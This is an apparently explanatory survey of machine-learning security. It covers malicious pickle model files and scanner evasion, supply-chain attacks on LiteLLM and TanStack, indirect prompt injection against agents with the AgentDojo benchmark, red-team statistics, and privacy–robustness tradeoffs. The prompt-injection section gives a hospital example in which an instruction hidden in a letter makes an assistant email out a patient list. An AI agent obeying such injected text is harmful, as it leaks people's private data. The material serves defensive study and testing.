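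Model files are a risk because some formats can contain programs. Python's pickle format stores a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function. A malicious file can therefore run commands on a user's computer as soon as it is loaded. In 2024, *Models Are Codes* reported 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts after three months of scanning a copy of Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. These counts include only what the scanner and its reviewers recognised.

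SafeTensors, a format that stores only weights, removes this risk, but the older pickle format is still in use. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle models, and 21% contained only pickle models.

Developers who need these files can use a scanner, which looks for forbidden functions, or a restricted loader, which permits only functions on a short list. Kellas and colleagues got two malicious models past two leading scanners, one by using functions the scanners did not list and the other by calling forbidden functions indirectly. The restricted loader in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, is stricter, but it could not load a model from 15.4% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they examined. One library's maintainers switched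 it off so their models would load.

PickleBall analyses the library that produced a model, works out which functions a legitimate model needs, and permits only those. In its developers' test on 336 models, it blocked all 84 malicious ones and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Users may be tempted to bypass the tool when a harmless model fails to load, and an attacker might misuse the functions it permits.

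A scanner test needs more than detection and false alarm rates. *Beyond F1* (2026) also measures how many files a scanner can handle, how often it finishes, and how much different tools overlap. If a scanner flags 20 of 1,000 files and crashes on 200 others, it has cleared 780 files, not 980.

Few models yet come with a signature or an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components such as the model's datasets, base model and licence. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites proposals for signed models and provenance records, along with research that identifies integrity checks as an unsolved problem in the language model supply chain. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), AI bills of materials have not yet been widely adopted.

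In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill contained the required fields, but these cover little more than the model's identity. Information on limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was sparse or missing. A compliance check that only requires a valid bill of materials would accept one that doesn't name the training data. Even a complete bill may be inaccurate, since the tool copies what the publisher wrote.

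### The LiteLLM incident

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that many applications use to connect to language models. They had obtained a publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's release process. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they apparently bypassed this process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, Python's public package index. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the computers that installed it and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. Such credentials may also give access to a company's stored model weights.

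PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the packages. LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer period is more plausible, because the library is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, since one company's automated systems may install a package many times.

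Comparing the LiteLLM package with its public source code would have revealed the attack, but reviewing the source code alone would not have, because that code was clean. LiteLLM later used the same comparison to check its earlier releases. A scanner that looks for known threats had little information to use at first, because the first user report arrived after 79 minutes.

Two simple measures would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions. The first is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package so that new releases are not installed automatically. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions and was unaffected, but PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. The second is to install only package versions that are at least three days old. This also delays urgent security fixes, so those need an exception.

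PyPI also recommends a publishing method that attaches a provenance record to each release, and LiteLLM adopted it after the attack. A release uploaded directly with a stolen credential would probably lack the usual record, so users can treat a missing record as a warning sign.

A different attack in May 2026 showed that a valid record is weaker evidence than a missing one. The attackers got their code into the automated build system of TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, and published 84 malicious package files with genuine provenance records. Every record correctly identified the project, build system and procedure. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used grading scheme for software builds, explains that the records were accurate but the build itself was compromised.

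Some reports claimed that these builds met SLSA Level 3, which requires that builds can't influence one another or access the signing credentials. The SLSA project disputes this and puts them at Level 2, which has no such requirement. The project has an interest in defending its scheme, but its explanation fits the attack, in which one build contaminated the next and exposed the signing credentials. A buyer should therefore ask which level the build system meets as well as whether a signature is valid. Even Level 3 would not detect harmful source code. Similarly, a perfect record of how a model was trained would not show that 250 documents in its dataset were poisoned.

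### Prompt injection in the running service

A language model application that was secure up to its release can still be attacked afterwards through the documents it reads. For example, a hospital might add an assistant that reads referral letters and books appointments. An attacker could hide an instruction in a letter telling the assistant to email the patient list to an outside address, which is called an indirect prompt injection.

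*AgentDojo* (2024) is a common benchmark for prompt injection attacks. It was released with 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. Each test case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text appears where outside text normally would, such as in an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that a program then checks the simulated system for the result of the attack, such as a money transfer or a sent email, which avoids the errors of a language model judge. The same paper describes over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, so scores are comparable only when testers used the same set.

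An attack success rate means little unless the tester also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Assistant | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| Refuses to use any tools | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| A second model checks each action | 74% | 68% | 6% |

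The assistant that refuses to use tools has the best security score but is useless. The third assistant scores six points lower on ordinary performance, but far fewer attacks succeed against it, and it is the most useful of the three under attack. *StepGuard* (2026) reports both security and performance figures for a similar design, in which a guard model checks each action before the agent carries it out.

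An agent can also seem secure because it isn't capable enough to carry out an attack. For example, an agent that doesn't know how to export a patient list can't leak it on an attacker's orders. AgentDojo therefore also gives the attacker's goals to the agent as ordinary user requests. If the third assistant achieves only half of the goals when users request them, its 6% attack success corresponds to 12% of the goals it can achieve, and the figure may rise when the hospital installs a more capable model.

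A simple defence is to ignore every instruction in a document, but users often want the agent to follow some of them, such as a referral letter's request for an appointment within two weeks. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that the StepGuard study also uses, includes helpful third-party instructions, longer tasks and plans that change along the way. A defence that scores well on other benchmarks only because it ignores all outside instructions should do worse on AgentDyn.

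Like other fixed tests, these benchmarks can overstate security, and AgentDojo acknowledges that its original attacks were relatively simple. The automatic check also tests only whether the attack achieved its stated goal. If the assistant opens the patient list but fails to send it, the attack counts as a failure, even though a slightly different letter might have succeeded.

### Why a missed attack proves little

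Organisations often hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to search the whole system for weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if the team finds none, the system may still have weaknesses that it missed.

Part of the reason is statistical. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate per attempt is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a persistent attacker would still be likely to get through. The bound also holds only if real attackers choose their methods as the red team did. For example, testing 300 variations of one hidden instruction doesn't measure how likely an attack with a stolen publishing credential is to succeed.

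The value of a failed search also depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose the hospital believes there is a 50% chance that its system has a serious weakness. If the red team would find such a weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. If the team would find one only 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 38%.

Few red teams know their own detection rate. An organisation can estimate it by secretly planting weaknesses, such as a backdoored model or an altered package, in a test copy of the system. The estimate is rough, since finding four of ten planted weaknesses gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%. It also covers only weaknesses that the organisers could think of, so it may miss unexpected routes such as the one used against LiteLLM, where the attackers got in through the security scanner.

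## What robustness defences do to privacy

When developers change a model to improve one property, their earlier measurements of its other properties no longer hold. Adversarial training is the best-known example. In 2019, Song and colleagues reported that it made image classifiers more robust but also made their training records easier to identify. Adversarial training usually increases leakage because the model memorizes more of its training data, but developers can sometimes reduce this memorization without losing robustness. Reviewers often cite the 2019 result as a general conflict between robustness and privacy, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

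### The 2019 experiment

Three of the six defences the team tested were forms of adversarial training. The standard form trains only on images altered with PGD. The distributional form replaces the fixed limit r with a penalty on the size of the change. The difference-based form trains on unaltered images and penalises the model if its output changes when PGD alters them. The other three defences, including interval bound propagation, were certified training methods.

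The models were trained on three image datasets. Yale Face has 2,414 photographs of 38 people under different lighting, 1,900 of which were used for training. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 small training pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The limit r was 8/255 for Yale Face and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 (about 25/255) for Fashion-MNIST.

All the main attacks flag an image as a member of the training set if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. The first attack measures confidence on the unaltered image, and the second measures it after altering the image with PGD. A third, for certified models, uses the lowest confidence that the proof allows within r. Members and non-members were equally likely in the test, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

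| Training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Attack accuracy, unaltered images | Attack accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 96.1% | 46.6% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| Distributional | 90.1% | 40.6% | 25.9% | 67.2% | 64.2% |
| Difference-based | 88.0% | 76.1% | 46.5% | 61.2% | 67.1% |

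Song and colleagues convert attack accuracy into a membership advantage, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. The better attack is 57.4% accurate against the ordinary model, which gives an advantage of 14.9% (calculated from the unrounded accuracy). With standard adversarial training, the advantage is 51.3%, about 3.5 times as high.

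The next table gives the advantage of the best attack on the most exposed model of each kind.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.7% | 37.7% | 52.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 29.0% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 51.3% | Not run on the full dataset |

All six defences made membership inference easier on Yale Face, but on Fashion-MNIST the three certified methods leaked less than ordinary training. The paper still concludes that all six make membership inference easier. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 survey, also describes the loss of privacy as common to adversarial and certified defences.

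The team also found the effect outside image data. In a model trained to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensor readings, adversarial training raised the membership advantage from 10.7% to 20.3%.

### Why the training records stand out

Adversarial training is meant to keep the model's answer the same when any input changes slightly, but it can only enforce this around the training examples. This leads to privacy leakage in three steps.

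1. The model has to fit a whole region around each training image, which gives each image more influence on the weights.
2. Much of this stability does not carry over to new images. The CIFAR-10 model resisted PGD on 96.1% of its training images but on only 46.6% of test images.
3. An attacker can alter an image and see how far the model's confidence falls. A small fall suggests that the image was in the training set.

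To measure the influence of single images directly, Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 images from the training set, retrained a robust model and an ordinary one, and measured how much each model's confidence on those images changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in all. Removing an image generally changed the robust model's confidence more.

The gap in robust accuracy between members and non-members is almost enough to explain the attack's success. An attacker who ignored confidence and flagged every image that the model still labels correctly after PGD would flag 96.1% of members and 46.6% of non-members, an advantage of 49.5%. The team's best attack, which also uses confidence, reached 51.3%.

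The employer in the hospital's threat model sees only the model's confidence and can't compute the gradients that PGD needs, although they could estimate them through queries. This limit matters little on CIFAR-10, where the attack was nearly as accurate with unaltered images as with altered ones. It matters more on Fashion-MNIST, where the attack's accuracy with unaltered images rose only from 57.1% for the ordinary model to 58.3% for standard adversarial training, compared with 64.5% when the attacker could alter the images.

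An attacker who can alter images doesn't need to know the exact limit r used in training. On Yale Face, the attacks worked best with limits of 9/255 or 10/255, slightly above the 8/255 used in training.

### What an accuracy of 75.7% means

Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the target model's own training and test data, which a real attacker couldn't do. This makes the attacks look somewhat stronger than they are, against both ordinary and robust models. Picking the best threshold afterwards would give even a worthless attack an average advantage of about 3% on Yale Face, which has only 514 test images, and less than 1% on the two larger datasets. Both effects are too small to explain the increases in the table.

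The choice of metric is a bigger problem. A threshold on confidence is the same as a threshold on the loss, and Carlini and colleagues found that a loss threshold identifies almost no members at low false positive rates. The simplified PGD attack has a similar weakness. It flags nearly half of all non-members, so a flag only doubles the odds of membership. If 1% of the candidates are members, a flagged person has about a 2% chance of being a member and an unflagged person has a 0.07% chance, so the attack is much better at ruling people out than at identifying members.

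The 2019 experiment shows that adversarial training makes members easier to distinguish on average. Measuring how many patients an employer could identify with confidence would require an attack calibrated to each record, such as LiRA.

*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) compared the confidence of models trained with and without each image. Adversarial training increased leakage significantly compared with ordinary training, mainly because robust models memorized many images that ordinary models did not. Images that ordinary models had already memorized were about as exposed as before, because models trained with and without those images were already easy to tell apart.

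This result supports the original finding. Adversarial training most harms the privacy of patients whom an ordinary model would have protected. It may do little further harm to a patient with a very unusual mole, who is exposed anyway. The hospital could therefore miss the increase in risk if it tests only the most vulnerable records.

### Robustness or overfitting?

Equally robust models can leak different amounts of membership information, so robustness itself does not cause the leakage. On CIFAR-10, standard and difference-based adversarial training reached almost the same robust accuracy on test images (46.6% and 46.5%), but their membership advantages were 51.3% and 34.2%. The difference-based model was much less robust on its training images, so its gap in robust accuracy between training and test images was 30 percentage points, compared with 49 for standard adversarial training.

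A second comparison varied the share of training images that PGD altered. With half of them altered, the CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 43.2%, and the best privacy attack was right 67.2% of the time. Altering all of them mostly made the model fit its training images more closely, raising robust accuracy by only 3.4 points but the attack's accuracy by 8.5 points.

Increasing the perturbation size, r, has a similar effect. As r rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the best attack's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.7%. Song and colleagues conclude that more robust models leak more. But the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images also grew, from 18 to 49 percentage points, so this experiment can't show whether the extra leakage came from the robustness or from the larger gap.

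The certified models on Fashion-MNIST fit their training data poorly. They classified only 75% to 90% of their training images correctly, and their accuracy on test images was similar, so an attacker had little difference between the two to exploit. To check this explanation, the team trained certified models on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which the models could fit. Leakage rose at first, from an attack accuracy of 71.5% with ordinary training to 78.5% at r = 0.75/255. It then fell to 72.7% at r = 1.5/255, where the model fit the training images less well.

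Developers can also reduce overfitting. Song and colleagues added a penalty to standard adversarial training that encourages the model's class scores to have similar statistics on altered and unaltered images.

| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, ordinary | 98.3% | 2.9% | 11.7% |
| Yale Face, adversarial | 96.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
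| Yale Face, adversarial with penalty | 94.8% | 88.5% | 26.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% | 29.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with penalty | 87.0% | 78.7% | 3.0% |

The penalty improved robustness and privacy on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the resulting model was far more robust than the ordinary model and leaked less, but it was 5 points less accurate on unaltered images. On Yale Face, the model still leaked more than twice as much as the ordinary one.

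These results suggest that overfitting is the main cause of the leakage, although the gap in robust accuracy doesn't predict leakage perfectly. The distributional model on CIFAR-10 had a gap of only 15 points but still leaked a lot, because its confidence also differed between unaltered training and test images. In *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Strobel and Shokri (2022) concluded that all the robust training methods of the time seemed to increase privacy risk, but that it was unclear whether robust training must always do so. Shokri also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

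### How the amount of data changes the result

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) shows mathematically that adversarial training can either increase or decrease overfitting in a simple linear classifier with two classes. Hayes measured overfitting as the gap between test and training loss.

In one of his examples, each record has 100 features that average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier has to learn which class has the higher average for each feature. With four training records, its estimate of a feature's average (after reversing the signs for the second class) has a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value of 1. Ordinary training gets the direction wrong only if the estimate falls below 0, which happens 2.3% of the time. With r = 0.5, adversarial training treats a feature differently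 if the estimate falls below 0.5, which happens about 16% of the time. The robust classifier therefore depends more on which records were sampled and has a larger loss gap.

Hayes proved the opposite for a perturbation of twice the class average (r = 2 in this example), where the robust classifier always has a smaller loss gap than the ordinary one. This case has limited practical value because a change of that size turns a typical record of one class into a typical record of the other, so a useful classifier should change its prediction. Hayes acknowledges that such inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

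His experiments used a more realistic limit of 8/255. He trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes and attacked them with a threshold learned from a separate model, which avoids one weakness of the 2019 attacks. The adversarially trained models resisted the attack better than the ordinary ones when trained on 200 to 500 images, but worse when trained on more. Leakage fell for both kinds of model as the dataset grew, but faster for ordinary models.

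The robust model leaked less than the other, but both kinds leaked most when the training set was small, so this result should give little reassurance to a hospital with 300 pictures. Hayes also used one threshold for all images. He reports that separate thresholds would have changed the attack's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but that figure is again an average.

In Hayes's linear example, the loss gap disappears for both robust and ordinary training as the number of records goes to infinity. More data should therefore ease the conflict eventually, though his CIFAR-10 results show that the difference between robust and ordinary models can widen before then. Hayes varied only the number of real images. The top model on RobustBench used millions of synthetic images, which might help a model learn stability that carries over to new pictures, but their effect on privacy also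 depends on their source. If a hospital trains an image generator on its patients' photographs, the generator may reproduce some of them, and a classifier trained on the generated images then learns from those copies too. A generator trained only on public pictures avoids this problem.

Early stopping takes less computation. Hayes cites Rice, Wong and Kolter, who showed that ending adversarial training early reduces overfitting on altered images. Jebreel and Sánchez found that ordinary models leaked much less to LiRA when trained with measures against overfitting. Developers can apply similar measures to a robust model, but they need to repeat the attack afterwards because adversarial training encourages more memorization.

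### Testing a robust candidate

When the hospital runs LiRA on its adversarially trained mole classifier, it needs to give the shadow models the same adversarial training. Otherwise they would show how confident ordinary models, rather than adversarially trained ones, are when trained with and without a given picture.

This makes the test slow. If each training step includes seven steps of PGD, training takes about eight times as long, so the 256 shadow models that took Jebreel and Sánchez 29 hours would take almost ten days. A hospital can first compare robust accuracy on training and test pictures, which requires only the candidate model. A large gap is a good reason to reject or retrain the candidate before running the full attack.

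Results should be reported separately for each class. Song and colleagues built a stronger attack that alters each image towards every wrong label in turn and trains a small network to recognise members of the training set from the model's outputs. Against the robust CIFAR-10 model, the attack's accuracy ranged from 69% for one class to 91% for another. An average over all images could similarly hide a high risk for melanoma patients.

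Some fixes change an attack's measured accuracy without changing what the model has memorized. The 2019 paper reports that temperature scaling, which divides the model's class scores by a constant above 1, lowered the attacks' accuracy on Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST. With a two-class mole classifier, it would make every confidence less extreme but keep the pictures in the same order of confidence, so an attacker could restore the original accuracy by moving the threshold.

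### Recovering what the training data look like

Robustness may also affect privacy by changing which features a model relies on. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a trained model to construct images resembling its training data, such as the face of a person the model can recognise. Ordinary models often rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help with classification but that a small perturbation can destroy. Adversarial training pushes a model towards patterns that survive such perturbations, which may let an attacker reconstruct clearer images.

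*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that several recent defences against model inversion work because they unintentionally make the model rely on non-robust features. If so, they improve privacy by making the model less robust. The paper also introduces a training method that lets developers trade one directly for the other.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes exceptions to that pattern. Adversarially trained models leaked far less than their high robustness would predict, although earlier work had found them more vulnerable to inversion. Two recent defences also appeared to improve privacy without the expected loss of robustness. A tester therefore can't infer inversion risk from a robustness score or a membership inference result, and has to run the inversion attack.

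### Keeping many good models

Developers can also resist attacks by keeping several models and switching when someone finds a weakness in one. They usually produce many models with nearly the same accuracy while trying different settings and random seeds. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best, typically 1% to 3%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such a set can improve robustness but also reveal more about the training data.

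Switching models helps only if the replacement makes different decisions on the attacked inputs. The two models' error rates on those inputs can't differ by more than the share on which the models disagree. If an attack fools the current model on 60% of pictures and the replacement disagrees with it on 10%, the replacement is still wrong on at least 50%.

The team tested this on small decision trees for six tabular datasets, covering subjects such as credit risk and repeat offending. They altered records to fool the best tree, then ran the other trees on the same altered records. Trees whose predictions on the original records differed more from the best tree's tended to do better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets.

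Ten image classifiers that recognise animals averaged 97.3% accuracy on unaltered images. PGD with r = 8/255 reduced accuracy to 44.0% for the attacked model and 61.7% for the other nine. Switching to another model thus recovered about 18 percentage points, but the replacements still misclassified more than a third of the images. The defence also requires someone to notice the attack and choose a suitable replacement.

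Outsiders who obtain several of the models can learn more about the training data, because each tree restricts which datasets could have produced it and an attacker can combine these restrictions. The researchers trained trees on 100 records, gave a reconstruction program up to 200 of the trees, and compared the recovered records with the originals. The reconstruction error fell as the program received more trees. Trees that differed from one another revealed more than trees similar to the best one, so the diversity that helps against attacks also makes the data easier to reconstruct.

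A single small tree reveals little by comparison. The researchers proved that the information such a tree can contain about its training data grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features. An organisation that checks each tree separately could therefore approve all of them and still disclose too much by publishing them together.

Reconstructing 100 records from complete trees is much easier than attacking a large dataset through a web interface. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish this kind of leakage from membership inference. They proved that changing one record in a dataset of 10,000 barely changes the Rashomon set, since every model in the old set stays in the new one if the tolerance rises by 0.02 percentage points. They argue that publishing the set should therefore reveal little about any one person in a large dataset.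 This is a weaker assurance than differential privacy, because one person's record could still determine whether a model exactly at the cut-off is in the set. In their tests on small neural networks, membership inference often but not always became easier as the number of models grew.

Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a diverse set of models internally and limiting how many of them outsiders can see. This works well for spare models that stay on the hospital's server, but less well if the hospital rotates models behind its web interface, because an attacker can then collect answers from each one. The privacy test should cover every model the hospital expects to use and allow the attacker to combine their answers.

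### Language models

The experiments by Song, Hayes, Hsu and their colleagues cover images, sensor readings and tables, and their results don't carry over directly to language models. The 2019 mechanism depends on training a model to give the same answer for every input within a region around each private record. Safety training usually teaches a language model to refuse certain requests. If its examples are unrelated to the private text in the pre-training data, there is no obvious reason for that text to become more exposed. But if the examples include prompts collected from real users, the model may memorize those prompts during safety training.

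A developer can test both possibilities by planting separate sets of canaries in the pre-training text and the safety-training examples, and running the same extraction attack before and after safety training. The attack should include jailbreaks, because a model that has learned to refuse requests for personal data may still have memorized it. Safety training would then appear to improve privacy if the attack used only ordinary extraction prompts.

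## What differentially private training does to robustness

DP-SGD can change a classifier's robustness because it affects where the classifier draws the boundaries between its classes, and an evasion attack succeeds by pushing an input across the nearest boundary. Some researchers have found private models easier to fool than ordinary ones, while others have trained private models that resist attacks better. Much of the disagreement comes from settings that don't affect ε, especially the clipping norm C and the step size η.

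### How noise and clipping move the boundary

With a batch size of B, the noise in DP-SGD's averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B. Over many steps, positive and negative noise partly cancels. If nothing pulled the weights back, T steps would leave each weight with a random error of about

η · σC · √T / B

Errors of this kind do little harm on ordinary inputs but a lot under attack. Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST digits, which have 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, has a random error of about 0.01 in each weight. On a digit with an ℓ2 size of 9, the errors largely cancel and shift the model's score by about 0.09. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to r = 0.1 can choose the direction of each change so that the errors add up, which shifts the score by about 0.63, seven times as much. A private model can therefore be almost as accurate as an ordinary one and still be much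 easier to fool.

Clipping shortens the longest gradients most, and these usually belong to unusual or difficult records. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) measured how steeply the loss rises when an MNIST input changes. With DP-SGD, the loss rose less steeply for most inputs than with ordinary training, but it rose very steeply for a separate group, which may be easy to attack. This is probably because clipping weakened the influence of rare cases, so the model never learned them properly.

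Clipping can also make a model more robust. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) analyses two classes of equal size, one tightly clustered and one widely spread. Suppose the classes have a single feature, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the narrow class, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the wide class. The boundary that mislabels the fewest unaltered records, 1.8%, is at −0.50, close to the narrow class. If an attacker can move each record by 0.5, its error rate rises to 30%, because half of the narrow class then crosses it. A boundary at −0.13 mislabels 3.9% of unaltered records, but 12% under the same attack.

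Ordinary training pulls the boundary towards −0.50 because the wide class has larger gradients in total. If the clipping threshold C is very small, clipping gives every record's gradient the same length, so the wide class loses this advantage and the boundary can settle farther from the narrow class. Bu and Zhang proved that, if the attack isn't too large, a private classifier is more robust than the ordinary one when its boundary lies between the best position without an attack and the best position under attack. They train only the position of the boundary, and they leave out the noise when explaining how clipping moves it.

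### Studies on both sides

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained private MNIST classifiers with σ = 1.3 and C = 1, which gave an ε below 5. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary model kept 81% of its correct answers and the private model kept 63%, so the small difference in clean accuracy explains little of the private model's lower accuracy under attack. The private model's decision boundaries were also about 15% closer to the images on average.

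The private model was also less accurate than the ordinary model on images altered without an attacker. Across 31 kinds of image damage, such as blur and fog, its average accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary model. On brightened images, its accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 96.7%. A hospital that trains its mole classifier with DP should therefore repeat its tests on pictures from new cameras.

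Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, tested two MNIST networks with many combinations of σ and C. Some private models seemed robust because PGD stopped making progress after about ten steps. They then tried the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, the attack fooled an ordinary network on 19.1% of the images and a private version with σ = 2 and C = 5 on 95.3%. Most of the private model's gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. This gradient masking gave PGD little useful information and made the model appear robust.

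These percentages measure how often the attack changed a correct label. Boenisch and colleagues ran no membership inference attacks, so the rise from 19% to 95% is not a loss of privacy. The ε in their tables is the perturbation size, not the privacy budget, which they don't state.

Bu and Zhang reported much better results on CIFAR-10. They took a network that had learned general image features from public photographs and trained only its last layer with DP. When they chose C and η for robustness, the private model resisted PGD better than a non-private model also tuned for robustness. When they kept ε the same but chose the settings for clean accuracy, the private model failed almost completely against PGD.

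| Study and data | ε | Attack | Ordinary model: clean, attacked | Private model: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursynbek and colleagues, MNIST | Below 5 | PGD, r = 0.1 (about 25/255) | 99.1%, 80.4% | 96.5%, 60.9% |
| Boenisch and colleagues, MNIST | Not stated | Boundary attack, ℓ2 limit 1 | 80.9% of correctly labelled images survive | 4.7% of correctly labelled images survive |
| Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10, tuned for robustness | 2 | PGD, r = 4/255 | 94.3%, 53.6% | 89.7%, 68.9% |
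| The same, tuned for accuracy | 2 | PGD, r = 4/255 | 94.6%, 16.0% | 92.9%, 0.2% |
| Bu and Zhang, Fashion-MNIST | 2 | Auto-PGD, r = 4/255 | 89.8%, 53.4% | 86.0%, 67.1% |
| Bu and Zhang, CelebA faces | 2 | PGD, r = 2/255 | 91.9%, 1.2% | 80.1%, 1.3% |

### Why the results differ

The boundary attack's success on one of Boenisch and colleagues' networks rose steeply with the amount of noise that DP-SGD adds, σC, where σ is the noise multiplier and C is the clipping norm.

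| σ | C | σC | Images fooled, ℓ2 limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 19.1% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 17.0% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 21.6% |
| 1.3 | 3 | 3.9 | 26.6% |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6.5 | 51.3% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 13 | 86.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 98.3% |

The four models with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee because C does not enter the calculation of ε, but raising C from 1 to 10 made the attack four times as successful. Clipping without noise did no visible harm. Neither clipping norm changes a gradient shorter than 1, but C = 10 adds ten times as much noise to it. With 12,000 training steps, η = 0.05 and B = 250, the formula for the random error per weight gives about 0.03 for C = 1 and 0.3 for C = 10.

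The network's design also matters. On the second network, the same increase in C raised the attack's success rate only from 38.5% to 57.2%, but even the rate at C = 1 was higher than the 27.5% under ordinary training. With an ℓ2 limit of 2, the private models with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 were slightly harder to fool than the ordinary ones on both networks.

The step size has a similar effect. In Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments with ε = 2, a step size 32 times as large raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7% but lowered robust accuracy at r = 2/255 from 81.0% to 27.0%. Non-private models also became much less robust with larger steps, so noise can't be the only cause. A team that tunes a private model for clean accuracy alone may therefore pick one of the least robust candidates.

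Tuning also weakens the privacy guarantee. The stated ε covers one training run, so a team that trains many models on the same patients' pictures and releases the best one reveals more than ε accounts for. The hospital could instead choose C and η using public skin photographs.

Tursynbek and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks. Gradient masking could have made their private models look more robust than they were, but not less, so their main finding that private models are less robust still stands. In a further experiment with larger clipping norms, private models appeared more robust as the attack grew stronger, which Boenisch and colleagues attribute to gradient masking.

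Bu and Zhang also used only gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking could have made their private models look more robust than they are. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, gave the same 68.9% on CIFAR-10 as PGD, so a badly chosen step size doesn't explain the result. A gradient-free attack would still be worth running before anyone relies on the figure.

A private model that is less accurate than an ordinary one on clean data will usually be less accurate under attack too. On CIFAR-10, Tursynbek and colleagues' private model had a clean accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 81.3% for their ordinary model. They considered comparing the two models' accuracy under attack uninformative, so they measured the distance to the decision boundary instead. That distance was about 11% shorter for the private model.

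Bu and Zhang report that a model trained without privacy or adversarial training could beat their private models on clean accuracy or robustness, but not both. A non-private model with adversarial training reached 93.4% on clean images and 83.1% at r = 4/255, beating the private model on both. DP can improve on the poor robustness of ordinary training, but in these experiments it did not replace a defence against adversarial examples.

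Bu and Zhang's best private results come from pretrained models in which DP-SGD adjusted only the last layer, so the noise never reached the features underneath. When they trained all the layers of pretrained networks to recognise smiles in the CelebA faces, nearly all the models collapsed at r = 2/255, with or without privacy, though they hadn't tuned those models carefully for robustness. Pretraining isn't strictly necessary for DP to improve robustness, since their small Fashion-MNIST network learned without it and was still more robust with DP than without.

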